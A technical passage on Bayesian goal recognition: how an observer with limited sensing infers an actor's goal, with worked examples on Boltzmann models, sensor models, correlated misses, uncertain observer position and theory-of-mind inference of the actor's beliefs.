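*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when a robot commits too soon to one prediction of what a person will do. In its simulation, a self-driving car has to turn left across the path of a human driver, who may go straight on or turn. The car uses a Boltzmann model and plans for both possibilities at first, then commits to one. When it started with equal probabilities and committed after a third of a second, the average closest distance between the cars was −0.76 metres, meaning they overlapped.

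Bajcsy and colleagues instead calculated the longest time the car could need to become 90% sure. They treated the car's belief as something the driver controls, and searched for the driving that would keep the car uncertain longest while remaining reasonably likely under the driver's true goal. When the car waited that long, the average closest distance was 0.55 metres. The calculation still depends on the actor model, so if β is too high, the car will reach 90% too easily and the calculated wait will be too short.

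Small errors in the model of the actor can badly distort the inference because Bayes' rule uses ratios of probabilities. Changing the probability of a stray step from 0.1 to 0.01 is a difference of only nine percentage points, but it makes the resulting odds about 12 times as extreme. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that when a person's reward is inferred from a finite set of demonstrations, the error can be arbitrarily large even if the assumed model of the person is close to the true one on average. The paper also gives conditions under which improving the human model always improves the inference. If the observer considers only a short list of goals, the error is limited, but the observer can still become arbitrarily sure of a wrong goal.

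### Belief that swings or sticks

When the model is too strict and the actor is erratic, the belief tends to swing between goals. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) trace an agent across a grid with three goals. It sets off on the best route to the first, then zigzags. The table shows the leading goal at five points on the path, both under Ramírez and Geffner's formula with β = 1 and under the version Masters and Sardina propose as a remedy.

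| Point on the path | Leading goal | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| w | 3 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| x | 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| y | 1 | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| z | 3 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

They also found that walking in circles can raise the probability the formula gives to the leading goal. When the agent first reaches v, the first goal has a probability of 0.969. After the agent loops back to v, the probability is 0.984, although the agent is no closer to any goal. Each loop adds the same amount to Δ for every goal. That would cancel out if the score were exp(−βΔ), but the 1 in the denominator of 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)) reduces the leading goal's score the most. As Δ grows, the 1 matters less, so the leading goal's probability rises. The corridor model doesn't have this fault, because a step right and a step left cancel exactly.

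The remedy uses exp(−βΔ) and lowers β as the path becomes harder to explain. For each goal, it divides the cost of the best possible route by the cost of the best route that includes the observed moves, then takes the highest of these ratios. This highest ratio is 1 if the path so far is optimal for at least one goal, and 0.5 if the moves double the cost for the goal they fit best. Masters and Sardina raise it to a power, 2 in the table, to get β. Lowering β keeps the goals in the same order but brings their probabilities closer together.

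The remedy has two drawbacks for a moving observer. Computing the ratio requires the actor's starting point and enough of its path to reveal the detours, and the observer may have seen neither. β also can't rise again during an episode, because a detour still counts towards the total however directly the actor moves afterwards.

An observer keeps believing in a wrong goal when the errors all favour that goal. Random stray steps tend to cancel out, but the effects of a habit add up. If an actor likes to keep close to a wall, and each step along the wall is eight times as likely under the wrong goal as under the right one, five steps shift the odds toward the wrong goal by a factor of more than 32,000. If both goals share the rest of the route, or the observer then loses sight of the actor, the observer gets no evidence to correct the mistake.

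### Letting the observer infer β

The observer can treat β as another unknown instead of calculating it from the path. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) proposes treating β as a measure of how well the model is predicting the person, whether or not the person is behaving rationally. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), Lu, Bui and colleagues keep a probability for each pair of goal and β, with β set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. After each move, they multiply each pair's probability by the probability of that move given that goal and β, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

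In a simplified corridor example, the observer considers a strict model and a loose one. The strict model gives a step toward the goal a probability of 0.98 and each of the two other actions 0.01. The loose model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Both models and both goals start out equally likely. The actor steps left, right and left again. With only the strict model, the observer would then be 99% sure that the goal is L. With both, the first two steps raise the loose model's probability to 92%, because the strict model makes such a reversal very unlikely. After the third step, the observer is only 61% sure of L.

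*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a joint belief over β and a person's objective for the same purpose. Behaviour can also change during an episode, so *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) gradually discounts old evidence about how the person is behaving. The robot chooses its action using the probabilities of all the behaviour levels, not just the most likely one.

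A low β shows only that the model fits the actor's behaviour badly. The actor might be careless, have a habit the model leaves out, or be acting on a mistaken belief. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming Boltzmann behaviour for people who were irrational in a different way, such as being short-sighted, made reward inference much worse. Assuming the right kind of irrationality with the wrong parameter was often still much better than assuming Boltzmann behaviour.

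### Fitting the model to recorded behaviour

The observer can fit β to recordings of actors whose goals are known. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) does this for people steering a cursor towards a target. Its model penalises each input for its angle away from the best direction, weighted 0.7, and for the difference between its strength and the best strength, weighted 0.3. A coarse grid search over parameter values, followed by a finer search, gave β = 10 on 1,968 recorded trajectories.

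This figure depends on the units used, so it is not comparable with a β of 1 for steps on a grid. With angles in radians, it makes an input 30 degrees off course about 39 times less likely than one aimed straight at the target. On 194 trajectories not used for fitting, the model picked the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters.

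Farhadi and colleagues also smoothed the probabilities over time and adjusted them on separate data to match how often the model was right. These corrections help because the update treats successive inputs as independent evidence. If someone pushes the stick slightly off course and holds it there, the update counts that one error many times.

Fitting β cannot capture a preference between equally short routes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or an office to the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. When the person sets off east, a model based on route length gives the two destinations equal probability, but an observer that knows the habit should favour the office.

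GRAIL learns such habits by imitation. It trains a separate policy for each goal on recordings of actors pursuing it, then compares the observed actions with those each policy would take. Elhadad and colleagues built a version of the park example in a 9 × 9 grid world with two goals and ten recorded paths for each. From the first 20–40% of a path, GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. A method that learned the best routes by trial and error did about as well as guessing, with an F₁ score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.3 to 0.5.

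The recordings and the test paths had the same artificial habit, so this is close to the best that imitation can do. With optimal actors, two goals and only 10% of the path visible, the trial-and-error method scored 0.80 and the best version of GRAIL scored 0.73. GRAIL also scores a goal by its average squared error rather than a probability, so the joint belief could not use the score directly. Elhadad and colleagues suggest calibrated probabilities as future work.

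### Adding a hidden behaviour type

An observer may know that actors have different habits without knowing which ones this actor has. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, therefore add a behaviour type τ to the joint belief. They give the example of two people who want coffee, one of whom goes straight to the machine while the other checks email first. The type stays fixed for the episode, and the prediction step becomes:

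pₜ(s, g, τ) = Σₛ′ P(s | s′, g, τ) × jₜ₋₁(s′, g, τ)

The correction works as before, and the observer sums over states and types to get its belief about the goal. With four types, the earlier table would grow from 4,800 entries to 19,200.

Including different types of actor in the model lets the observer explain a detour without changing its mind about the goal. For example, a direct walker might swerve away from a wall towards goal B with probability 0.8 if its goal is B and 0.1 if its goal is A, while an actor that dislikes walls would do so with probability 0.8 under either goal. If the observer considers only direct walkers, two such swerves raise the probability of B from 50% to 98%. If it starts by giving both types equal probability, the same swerves raise it to only 66%.

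Zhang, Huang and colleagues learned the actor model by fine-tuning a vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text, on recorded paths labelled with the actor's goal and type. The model receives a picture of the grid and a text description of a goal and type, and predicts probabilities for the actor's next action. The belief update then uses these probabilities.

The observer runs this network only when the actor is in view, because running it for every place a hidden actor might be would take too long. One version of the observer always uses the network's predictions for a visible actor. Another uses them only when the network's confidence is high, and otherwise uses a simple rule based on distance to the goal.

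They also taught an observer where to move using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The observer's input is an image summarising the current belief about the actor's position and goal. It receives rewards for keeping the actor in view, reducing its uncertainty about the goal and identifying the goal correctly.

The test set had 1,535 cases, covering three grid sizes, three starting distances and four behaviour types. The table gives the average convergence score in per cent. The score is higher when the observer settles on the true goal earlier. The symbolic baseline uses hand-written rules throughout.

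| Grid | Starting distance | Symbolic baseline | Network always trusted | Network trusted if confident | Trained observer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 37 | 38 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 29 | 25 | 31 | 30 |
| 10 × 10 | 7 | 24 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| 12 × 12 | 3 | 37 | 31 | 40 | 33 |
| 12 × 12 | 5 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| 12 × 12 | 7 | 25 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| 15 × 15 | 3 | 37 | 33 | 39 | 38 |
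| 15 × 15 | 5 | 27 | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| 15 × 15 | 7 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 23 |

Always trusting the network gave a lower score than the baseline in all nine settings. The loss was greatest at distance 3, plausibly because the observer sees the actor more often there and so uses the network more. The largest drop was on the 10 × 10 grid at that distance, where convergence fell from 38% to 28%. Using the network only when it was confident brought convergence back to 37%. Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that low-confidence predictions can corrupt the belief update.

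The confidence check prevented most of the harm, but the network added little. The version with the check did better than the baseline in three settings, the same in three and worse in three. A simpler way to protect the update is to keep every probability above zero, so that one bad prediction cannot eliminate the true goal. Zhang, Ip and colleagues do this for actions that do not fit a plan.

The trained observer policy did best on the two larger grids at distances 5 and 7, where it beat the next-best method by 2 to 4 percentage points. It did worse than the baseline on the 10 × 10 grid at distance 7 and on the 12 × 12 grid at distance 3. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance, because the published results have no margins of error and each setting had about 170 cases if they were spread evenly.

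It is also unclear how much the behaviour types helped, because Zhang, Huang and colleagues did not report a comparison without them. They generated the training and test cases by the same procedure, so the results don't show how the observer would handle an actor whose habits fit none of the four types.

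## Modelling what the observer can see from where it stands

The update also needs the sensor model, P(o | s, u), whose probabilities sum to 1 over all observations o for each actor state s and observer state u. Once an observation arrives, only the ratios between its probabilities under different actor states matter, because any factor they share cancels when the observer rescales the joint belief.

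Most of the sensor model usually follows from geometry. LeGrand and Ferrari note that detection may depend on only part of an object's state, such as its position but not its velocity. If detection depends only on the actor's position, then on a 20 × 20 grid with four headings the observer needs one calculation per cell (400) instead of one per actor state (1,600).

### Field of view and line of sight

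In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the observer sees a five-by-five square of cells in the direction it faces. It stands in the middle of the back row, so it sees two cells to each side and none behind it. It can't see a cell if an obstacle blocks the direct line of sight to that cell. If the actor is in a visible cell, the observer learns the actor's position. Otherwise, it receives a "not observed" signal.

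Let v(s, u) be 1 if the actor's cell is visible from u and 0 if it isn't. Then:

P(actor seen in cell c | s, u) = v(s, u) if the actor is in cell c, and 0 otherwise

P(not observed | s, u) = 1 − v(s, u)

When nothing blocks the observer's view, the "not observed" signal rules out a quarter of a 10 × 10 grid but only 6% of a 20 × 20 grid.

The observer can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay still. It receives an observation at every time step whatever it does, so it has no separate action for looking. On open ground, a step forward replaces 5 of the 25 visible cells and a turn replaces 16. The general framework also allows detection probabilities between 0 and 1, so a step closer could, for example, raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.7.

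In both of Amato and Baisero's test domains, the observer sees the actor either perfectly or not at all, but the rule differs. In the corridor, the observer must spend a step on an "observe" action to see the actor. This action loses 2 points, whereas a step of work would earn 10, but it reveals the actor's position wherever the actor is. In the room with task stations, the observer sees the actor whenever the two are in line of sight, without a special action. To fit the corridor's rule into P(o | s, u), u has to record both the observer's position and whether it looked.

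Both domains use the same blank symbol when the observer doesn't see the actor, but the blank is evidence of the actor's position only in the room, where it rules out every position in the observer's line of sight. In the corridor, a blank means only that the observer chose not to look, which it could have done wherever the actor was.

### Missing reports and non-detections

A report is missing if the sensor was off or its message never arrived, whereas a non-detection comes from a sensor that was on and detected nothing. The table compares the two cases for the sensor aimed at cell 4 in the earlier corridor example, where goals L and R started out equally likely. The last row is for an observer that receives no signal and can't tell why, but knows that the sensor is off 30% of the time.

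| What the observer knows | Probability if the actor is in cell 4 | Probability if it is elsewhere | Resulting probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor was off | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| The sensor was on and silent | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.762 |
| No signal, for an unknown reason | 0.37 | 0.965 | 0.649 |

The last row is a weighted average of the first two. If the actor is in cell 4, for example, the probability of no signal is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.37.

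A missing report can also be evidence. Suppose the observer tracks the actor using a tag that loses its signal 60% of the time in an underpass and 5% of the time elsewhere. A lost signal then multiplies the odds that the actor is in the underpass by 12. A camera that watched the underpass and saw nobody would lower those odds.

In *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring*, Cantoni, Rauschendorfer and colleagues (2025) work out when gaps in a record can safely be ignored. They studied young cancer patients who wore Fitbits and sometimes took them off. The hidden state was the patient's level of activity, and the observations were heart rate and step counts. The gaps can be ignored only if they are unrelated to the missing measurements once the hidden states are known, and also unrelated to the hidden states themselves given the recorded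 data. The second condition fails if people are more likely to wear the device when they exercise.

In goal recognition, the observer can ignore a missing report if the probability that it goes missing depends only on things the observer knows, such as the observer's own position. A radio link that fails whenever the observer goes behind a hill causes no bias. If the probability depends on the actor's state, the observer has to include that dependence in the sensor model. *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) makes the same distinction between a constant probability of omission and one that varies with the state.

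### Missed detections, false alarms and position error

Hague and Wolek (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Ground Target Search by a UAV in an Urban Environment*, give a fuller sensor model for a drone looking for a car on city streets. The car is visible if it is within range and no building crosses the straight line between it and the drone. The range depends on how many pixels the car has to fill in the image. With f = 1 for a visible car and f = 0 for a hidden one, their model is:

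P(nothing | s, u) = (1 − μ) × (1 − p × f)

P(report at r | s, u) = (1 − μ) × p × f × η(r | s) + μ × w(r)

Here p is the probability of detecting a visible car, and μ is the probability of a false alarm at each step. The term η(r | s) is the probability that a real detection of a car in state s gives position r, and it follows a bell curve around the car's true position. The term w(r) is the probability that a false alarm gives position r.

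In the first formula, the factor 1 − μ is the same for every state, so it cancels. False alarms in this model therefore don't change what the observer learns from seeing nothing, but they weaken the evidence from a sighting.

Suppose p is 0.9, μ is 0.05 and a false alarm is equally likely to be at any of 20 visible cells. A real detection is at the right cell 60% of the time and at each of the four neighbouring cells 10% of the time. The probability of a report at a given cell is then 0.516 if the actor is there, 0.088 if it is in a neighbouring cell and 0.0025 if it is anywhere else. The report almost rules out distant cells, but it is only about 6 times as likely if the actor is in the reported cell as it is if the actor is in a particular neighbour. If those two cells are on different branches of a junction, the observer should still have some doubt about the goal.

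The 0.0025 is the false-alarm rate divided by the number of cells in which a false alarm could occur. Without that division, the observer would compare the chance of a false alarm anywhere with the chance of a real detection in one particular place. The 2019 paper *Active Object Tracking using Context Estimation* omits the division. When the target is outside the camera's cone of view, the paper gives a report the same value wherever it falls.

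*Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) does include it, and also lets both error rates depend on how large the target looks. From high up, a helipad can be in the picture but too small to detect, so the drone has to choose between a wide view and a zoomed one. For each range of apparent sizes, the detection rate is represented by a Beta distribution, which works like a count of past hits and misses. A prior worth 9 hits and 1 miss gives a rate of 0.9. If ten trials on known targets then produce 4 hits, the totals become 13 hits and 7 misses, and the rate falls to 0.65.

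These differences matter when the observer sees nothing. If it would detect the actor 95% of the time nearby but only 30% of the time far away, a non-detection should multiply the weight of a nearby cell by 0.05 and that of a distant cell by 0.7, ignoring false alarms. Using the average rate of 62.5% for both would multiply each weight by 0.375 and give too little weight to the distant cells.

A sensor can also be too coarse to tell some states apart. In *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, Wayllace, Keren and colleagues (2020) group states that give the same reading, such as a hallway and the office next to it. A reading can't change the relative odds of two states in the same group, so the observer has to rely on the actor model to separate them. Their observer doesn't move, but a designer can improve the sensor to split a group. A moving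 observer may be able to split one by going closer.

### Repeated misses

Suppose a sensor detects nothing with probability 0.1 when an actor is present and with probability 0.95 when the actor is absent. One non-detection then favours absence by a factor of 9.5. If the observer treats five non-detections in a row as independent, together they favour absence by a factor of 9.5⁵, or about 77,000.

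But the misses may all have the same cause. There is a 0.1 probability that a parked van is blocking the view, in which case the sensor can never fire. If the view is clear, the sensor always detects a present actor and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the actor is absent. Five silences then have probability 0.1 if the actor is present, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95⁵ = 0.80 if it is absent. The correct ratio is about 8 to 1 in favour of absence, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the last four looks.

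With the van, the readings are independent only if the observer also knows whether the van is there. Adding the van to the hidden state fixes this. The table shows this for an actor that stays put and is equally likely to be present or absent at the start. After the sensor stays silent five times, the observer walks round to the other side, where the van can't block its view, and the sensor fires.

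| Actor | Van | At the start | After five silences | After firing from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | No | 0.450 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Present | Yes | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.715 |
| Absent | No | 0.450 | 0.777 | 0.249 |
| Absent | Yes | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.036 |

The observer now gives a 72% probability that the actor is present. An observer that had treated the silences as independent would still put the odds at about 4,300 to 1 against, so it would dismiss a correct detection as a false alarm.

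In the full problem, the joint belief becomes j(s, g, x), where x is the obstruction, and the sensor model becomes P(o | s, u, x). One possible obstruction doubles the size of the table, and ten independent ones multiply it by 1,024. A moving obstruction also needs its own motion model. In a crowd, people block the view of one another, so *A Bayesian Filter for Multi-view 3D Multi-object Tracking with Occlusion Handling* (2020) makes the chance of detecting each person depend on where everyone else is. Most tracking programs leave out this dependence to save computation.

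Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, avoid listing obstructions. Their robot looks for doors and signs, and it gives less weight to a look taken close to an earlier one. In their simpler version, the weight α rises in proportion to the distance from the nearest earlier viewpoint, from 0 at the same spot to 1 at three metres. The robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by

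α × P(o | hypothesis) / P(o) + (1 − α)

If presence and absence are equally likely beforehand and the sensor above detects nothing from 1.5 metres away, the odds against presence become 2.4 to 1 instead of 9.5 to 1. A second failure to detect anything from the same spot doesn't change these odds.

With this method, the robot doesn't need to know the cause of the misses, but it has to remember where it has already looked. The method also suits doors better than actors, because an actor may have walked into view since the last look, so a second look from the same spot can be informative. Including the obstruction in the hidden state allows for this, because the actor model updates the actor's estimated position between looks.

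Search theory deals with the same problem. Stone and colleagues trace the field to sources including B. O. Koopman's 1956 papers. It gives each area a detection function, the probability that a given amount of searching would find the object if it were there. If misses are independent, the function approaches 1 as the search continues, but with the van it stops at 0.9 however long the observer looks.

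Stone and colleagues allowed for misses with a shared cause when they analysed the first six days of the search for Flight 447, during which aircraft and ships found no debris. For each possible crash site, they multiplied the chances of a miss on each pass to get q, the probability that the whole search would fail. They thought a working search was unlikely to find nothing for so long, so they assumed a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. This raised the probability of failure to 0.7 + 0.3q. Six days without a sighting could therefore reduce a site's weight by at most 30%, however many passes had covered it.

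The team also allowed for the possibility that both flight recorders' beacons had failed for the same reason when it estimated the chance of detecting them. If the beacons had survived or failed independently in the crash, the ships would have had a 92% chance of detecting at least one within range. The team gave three-quarters of the weight to the possibility that both survived or neither did, which lowered the chance to 77%. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the team would not have found the wreck if it had treated the area as searched and empty.

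### When the observer is unsure of its own position

So far the observer has known u exactly. Amato and Baisero give it a perfect reading of its own state at every step, and Velez and colleagues assume that their robot knows its location. A real robot may know only roughly where it is, and then it doesn't know which places it has just seen to be empty.

The solution is to make u another hidden variable. The joint belief becomes j(s, g, u), and the observer conditions on the commands it gave instead of the positions it reached. If a is its latest command, the prediction is:

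pₜ(s, g, u) = Σₛ′ Σᵤ′ P(s | s′, g) × P(u | u′, a) × jₜ₋₁(s′, g, u′)

The correction still multiplies each entry by P(o | s, u), but o now includes any readings of the observer's own position, such as a landmark sighting or a satellite fix.

Suppose an actor is in the left street if it wants green and in the right street if it wants purple, and the two goals are equally likely. The observer is 80% sure that it is looking down the left street and 20% sure that it is the right one. It has perfect sight and sees nobody. There is now an 80% chance that the observer is looking left and the actor wants purple, and a 20% chance that the observer is looking right and the actor wants green. If a street sign then shows that the observer is looking down the right street, it can be certain that the goal is green, although it hasn't seen the actor.

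An observer that averaged the sensor model over its possible positions, instead of keeping u in the table, would also get 80% for purple after the first look. But it could no longer use the street sign to correct its belief about the goal. If it looked four more times without moving, it would count the same uncertainty about its position five times and reach odds of 1,024 to 1 on purple, when the correct odds are still 4 to 1. Its own position has the same effect here as the parked van.

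A robot can also use non-detections to work out its own position. Hoffmann, Spranger and colleagues (2005), in *Making Use Of What You Don't See*, had a robot update its belief about its position when it failed to see a landmark it expected to see. They explain that programs usually ignored this evidence because it is weaker than a sighting and because sensors often miss landmarks within range. They therefore modelled the sensor more carefully. In their problem the landmarks' positions are known and the robot's is not, whereas in goal recognition the actor's position is always uncertain. When the observer's position is uncertain too, a single observation can change the belief about either position.

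Tracking u exactly requires a much larger table. On the 20 × 20 grid with four headings, the observer could be in any of 1,600 states, so the table would grow from 4,800 entries to 7.68 million. If the observer knows its heading and can narrow its position to nine cells, the table needs only 43,200 entries.

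## Actors that hold their own beliefs or respond to being watched

An observer that models an actor using only its position and goal assumes that the actor knows where everything is. When the actor is searching for lost keys, or walking to a café without knowing that it closed last week, the observer also has to estimate what the actor believes.

The hidden state then has two parts, s = (w, m). The first part, w, is the state of the world, including the actor's position and anything it may be wrong about, such as what is in each drawer. The second, m, is the actor's own belief about w, which is itself a probability distribution. The prediction step becomes:

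pₜ(w, m, g) = Σ jₜ₋₁(w′, m′, g) × π̂(a | m′, g) × P(w | w′, a) × P(m | m′, a, w)

The sum runs over every previous world state w′, previous actor belief m′ and action a. The actor chooses its action based on its belief, but the action's result depends on the real world. The last factor is the probability that the actor then sees something that changes its belief from m′ to m. The observer usually can't tell what the actor has seen, so it has to allow for every possibility. The correction step stays the same.

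### Searching the drawers

Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, model the actor as an agent solving a POMDP of its own. In their example, an actor is looking for item A, item B or both, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It starts with these beliefs about where the items are:

| Item | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

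When the actor looks in an open drawer, it has a 20% chance of missing an item that is there, but it never sees an item that isn't there. The observer knows all these figures. The observer sees the actor open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, and may have missed other actions in between. It never learns what the actor saw.

Going back to drawer 1 makes sense for an actor that wants A. If it looks in drawer 1 and doesn't find A, its belief that A is there falls from 60% to 23%, so it tries drawer 2. If it doesn't find A there either, its belief that A is in drawer 1 rises back to 60%. An actor that wants B has more reason to start with drawer 2. If it doesn't find B there, its best option is drawer 3, which it believes has a 58% chance of holding B.

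The algorithm gives probabilities of 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both. The odds on A over B have risen only from 1:1 to 1.7:1. The change is small partly because the record may have gaps. An actor that wants B could have searched drawers 2 and 3 unseen before it opened drawer 1.

To get these figures, a POMDP planner first works out the expected cost of reaching each goal from any belief the actor might hold. The cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the expected cost from the belief that results, averaged over what the actor might see:

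Q(m, a, g) = c(m, a) + Σ P(z | m, a) × V(m_z, g)

Here z is something the actor might see, m_z is its belief after seeing z, and V is the planner's expected cost. The Boltzmann rule turns these costs into action probabilities, using the actor's belief in place of its position.

The recogniser then simulates many complete searches for each goal. At each step, it draws an action from the Boltzmann rule, draws what the actor sees, and updates the actor's belief. The search ends when the actor reaches its goal. The recogniser estimates P(observations | goal) as the share of simulated searches that contain the observed actions in the right order, and uses this estimate in Bayes' rule.

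Ramírez and Geffner tested this with 10,000 simulated searches per goal, giving the recogniser a random selection of the actor's actions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the recogniser ranked the true goal as most likely or tied for most likely.

| Domain | States | 30% of actions seen | 50% seen | 70% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2,304 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Drawers | 3,072 | 77 | 80 | 93 |
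| Kitchen | 69,120 | 73 | 85 | 95 |

The test actors followed the same planner's lowest-cost choices, so the results apply to an observer whose model of the actor is close to correct. The observer also knew the actor's initial belief. Ramírez and Geffner suggest relaxing this assumption by listing several possible initial beliefs, giving each a prior, and computing a probability for every pair of goal and initial belief.

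### When a goal and a belief explain the same action

An observer that doesn't know the actor's initial belief can explain one action in several ways. An actor that opens drawer 1 may want A and believe A is there, or want B and wrongly believe B is there.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, A is in drawer 1 and B is in drawer 2. The actor is equally likely to want either item. There is an 80% chance that it knows where each one is and a 20% chance that it has them the wrong way round. 90% of the time, it first opens the drawer where it thinks its item is. Once it has looked inside, it knows where both items are, and it acts on its goal 95% of the time. After opening drawer 1, for example, that means taking A if it wants A and moving on to drawer 2 if it wants B.

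| Goal | Initial belief | At the start | After opening drawer 1 | After moving on to drawer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| A | Wrong way round | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| B | Correct | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| B | Wrong way round | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

When the actor opens drawer 1, the probability of A rises to 74%. An observer that assumed the actor's belief was correct would have put it at 90%. If the two initial beliefs had been equally likely, opening drawer 1 would have provided no information about the goal.

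The actor's next action helps the observer tell the explanations apart, because by then the actor has seen what is in the drawer. If it leaves A and moves on to drawer 2, the probability of B rises to 87%, and the probability that the actor started with the wrong belief rises from 20% to 61%. If it takes A instead, the probability of A is 98%.

Evidence about what the actor knows can help before it acts. An observer that saw the actor put A in drawer 1 an hour ago can rule out most of the mistaken beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have needed a book so badly that he went in case it was. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box.

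### How people infer goals and beliefs together

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's Bayesian theory of mind model infers an agent's beliefs and desires together by treating the agent as a POMDP planner. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested an extended version against people's judgements in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

In the main example, a student leaves the office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots for trucks. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this inferred that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. A recogniser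 that considered only the trucks on campus could not have inferred this, because the Mexican truck was not there.

The model represents the student's goal as a utility for each truck and subtracts a small amount for each step. The student sees everything in their line of sight, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule. The observer starts with a grid of possible utilities and initial beliefs, and computes how well each combination explains the student's path.

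Sixteen people watched animations of such paths and rated how much the student wanted each truck and what the student had first believed about the far spot. In another experiment, the participants couldn't see where three food carts were and had to infer the locations from the path of someone who could see them. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

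| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student already knows where every truck or cart is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing the student's uncertainty from the model made its predictions worse for desires as well as beliefs, which is good evidence that people infer the two together. The results for beliefs alone are less decisive. A simple formula based on the student's direction of movement predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although Baker and colleagues had to fit the formula's weights to those ratings. The correlation of 0.91 for desires also comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of path, not from finer differences among the 73 scenarios.

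These correlations measure agreement with human observers. The students were animations with no real beliefs, so the experiments could not test whether the inferences were correct.

Some paths are much more informative than others. If the student goes straight to the Korean truck, both people and the model can infer little about how the student ranks the other two. If the student checks the far spot, finds it empty and comes back, the student evidently wanted one of the missing trucks, but the path doesn't show which one.

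The experiment with the carts matters for an observer with a limited view because the actor's path can reveal parts of the world that the observer can't see. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied when watching is worth the cost. In their treasure-hunting game, players could pay a little to watch a better-informed character take one step, or pay more to take a step themselves. Their model infers the character's goal and estimates whether the character's future steps will reveal anything useful. Across 54 game levels, the number of steps the model watched correlated at 0.83 with the number people watched. In one level, people stopped watching after about four steps, once they could tell that the character was after a different treasure and would not lead them to what they needed.

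Researchers have since replaced the planner with a language model. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, compare hypotheses that each pair a goal with a belief, such as "wants wine and thinks it is in the cabinet". At each step, a language model estimates how likely the person's action is under each hypothesis, and the program multiplies each hypothesis's estimates together. They tested the method on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about videos of people looking for things in a flat. It answered 81.3% correctly, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method and 93.0% for people.

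The method did better on questions about beliefs (87.1%) than on questions about goals (76.9%). The large language model got only 60% of the goal questions right when it estimated action probabilities without help from a smaller model trained on household examples. This suggests that broad knowledge of the world is not enough to model actors well in a particular setting.

### Mistaken plans and goals about other people's beliefs

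*Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses logic instead of probabilities to represent what the actor believes. In its example, Alice is taking a cake to Eve's party but has the wrong address. Her plan is "ill-formed", because it would work if her beliefs were true but will fail in reality. If she threw the cake away after buying it, her plan would be "incoherent", because it would fail even if her beliefs were true.

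If Alice's plan is ill-formed because she has the wrong address, an observer that wants to help can correct it. If her plan looks incoherent, the observer should first suspect that it has misunderstood her beliefs. In the joint belief, an ill-formed plan gives a high probability to entries in which m is wrong about w, whereas an incoherent plan fits none of the entries well, so Zₜ is very small.

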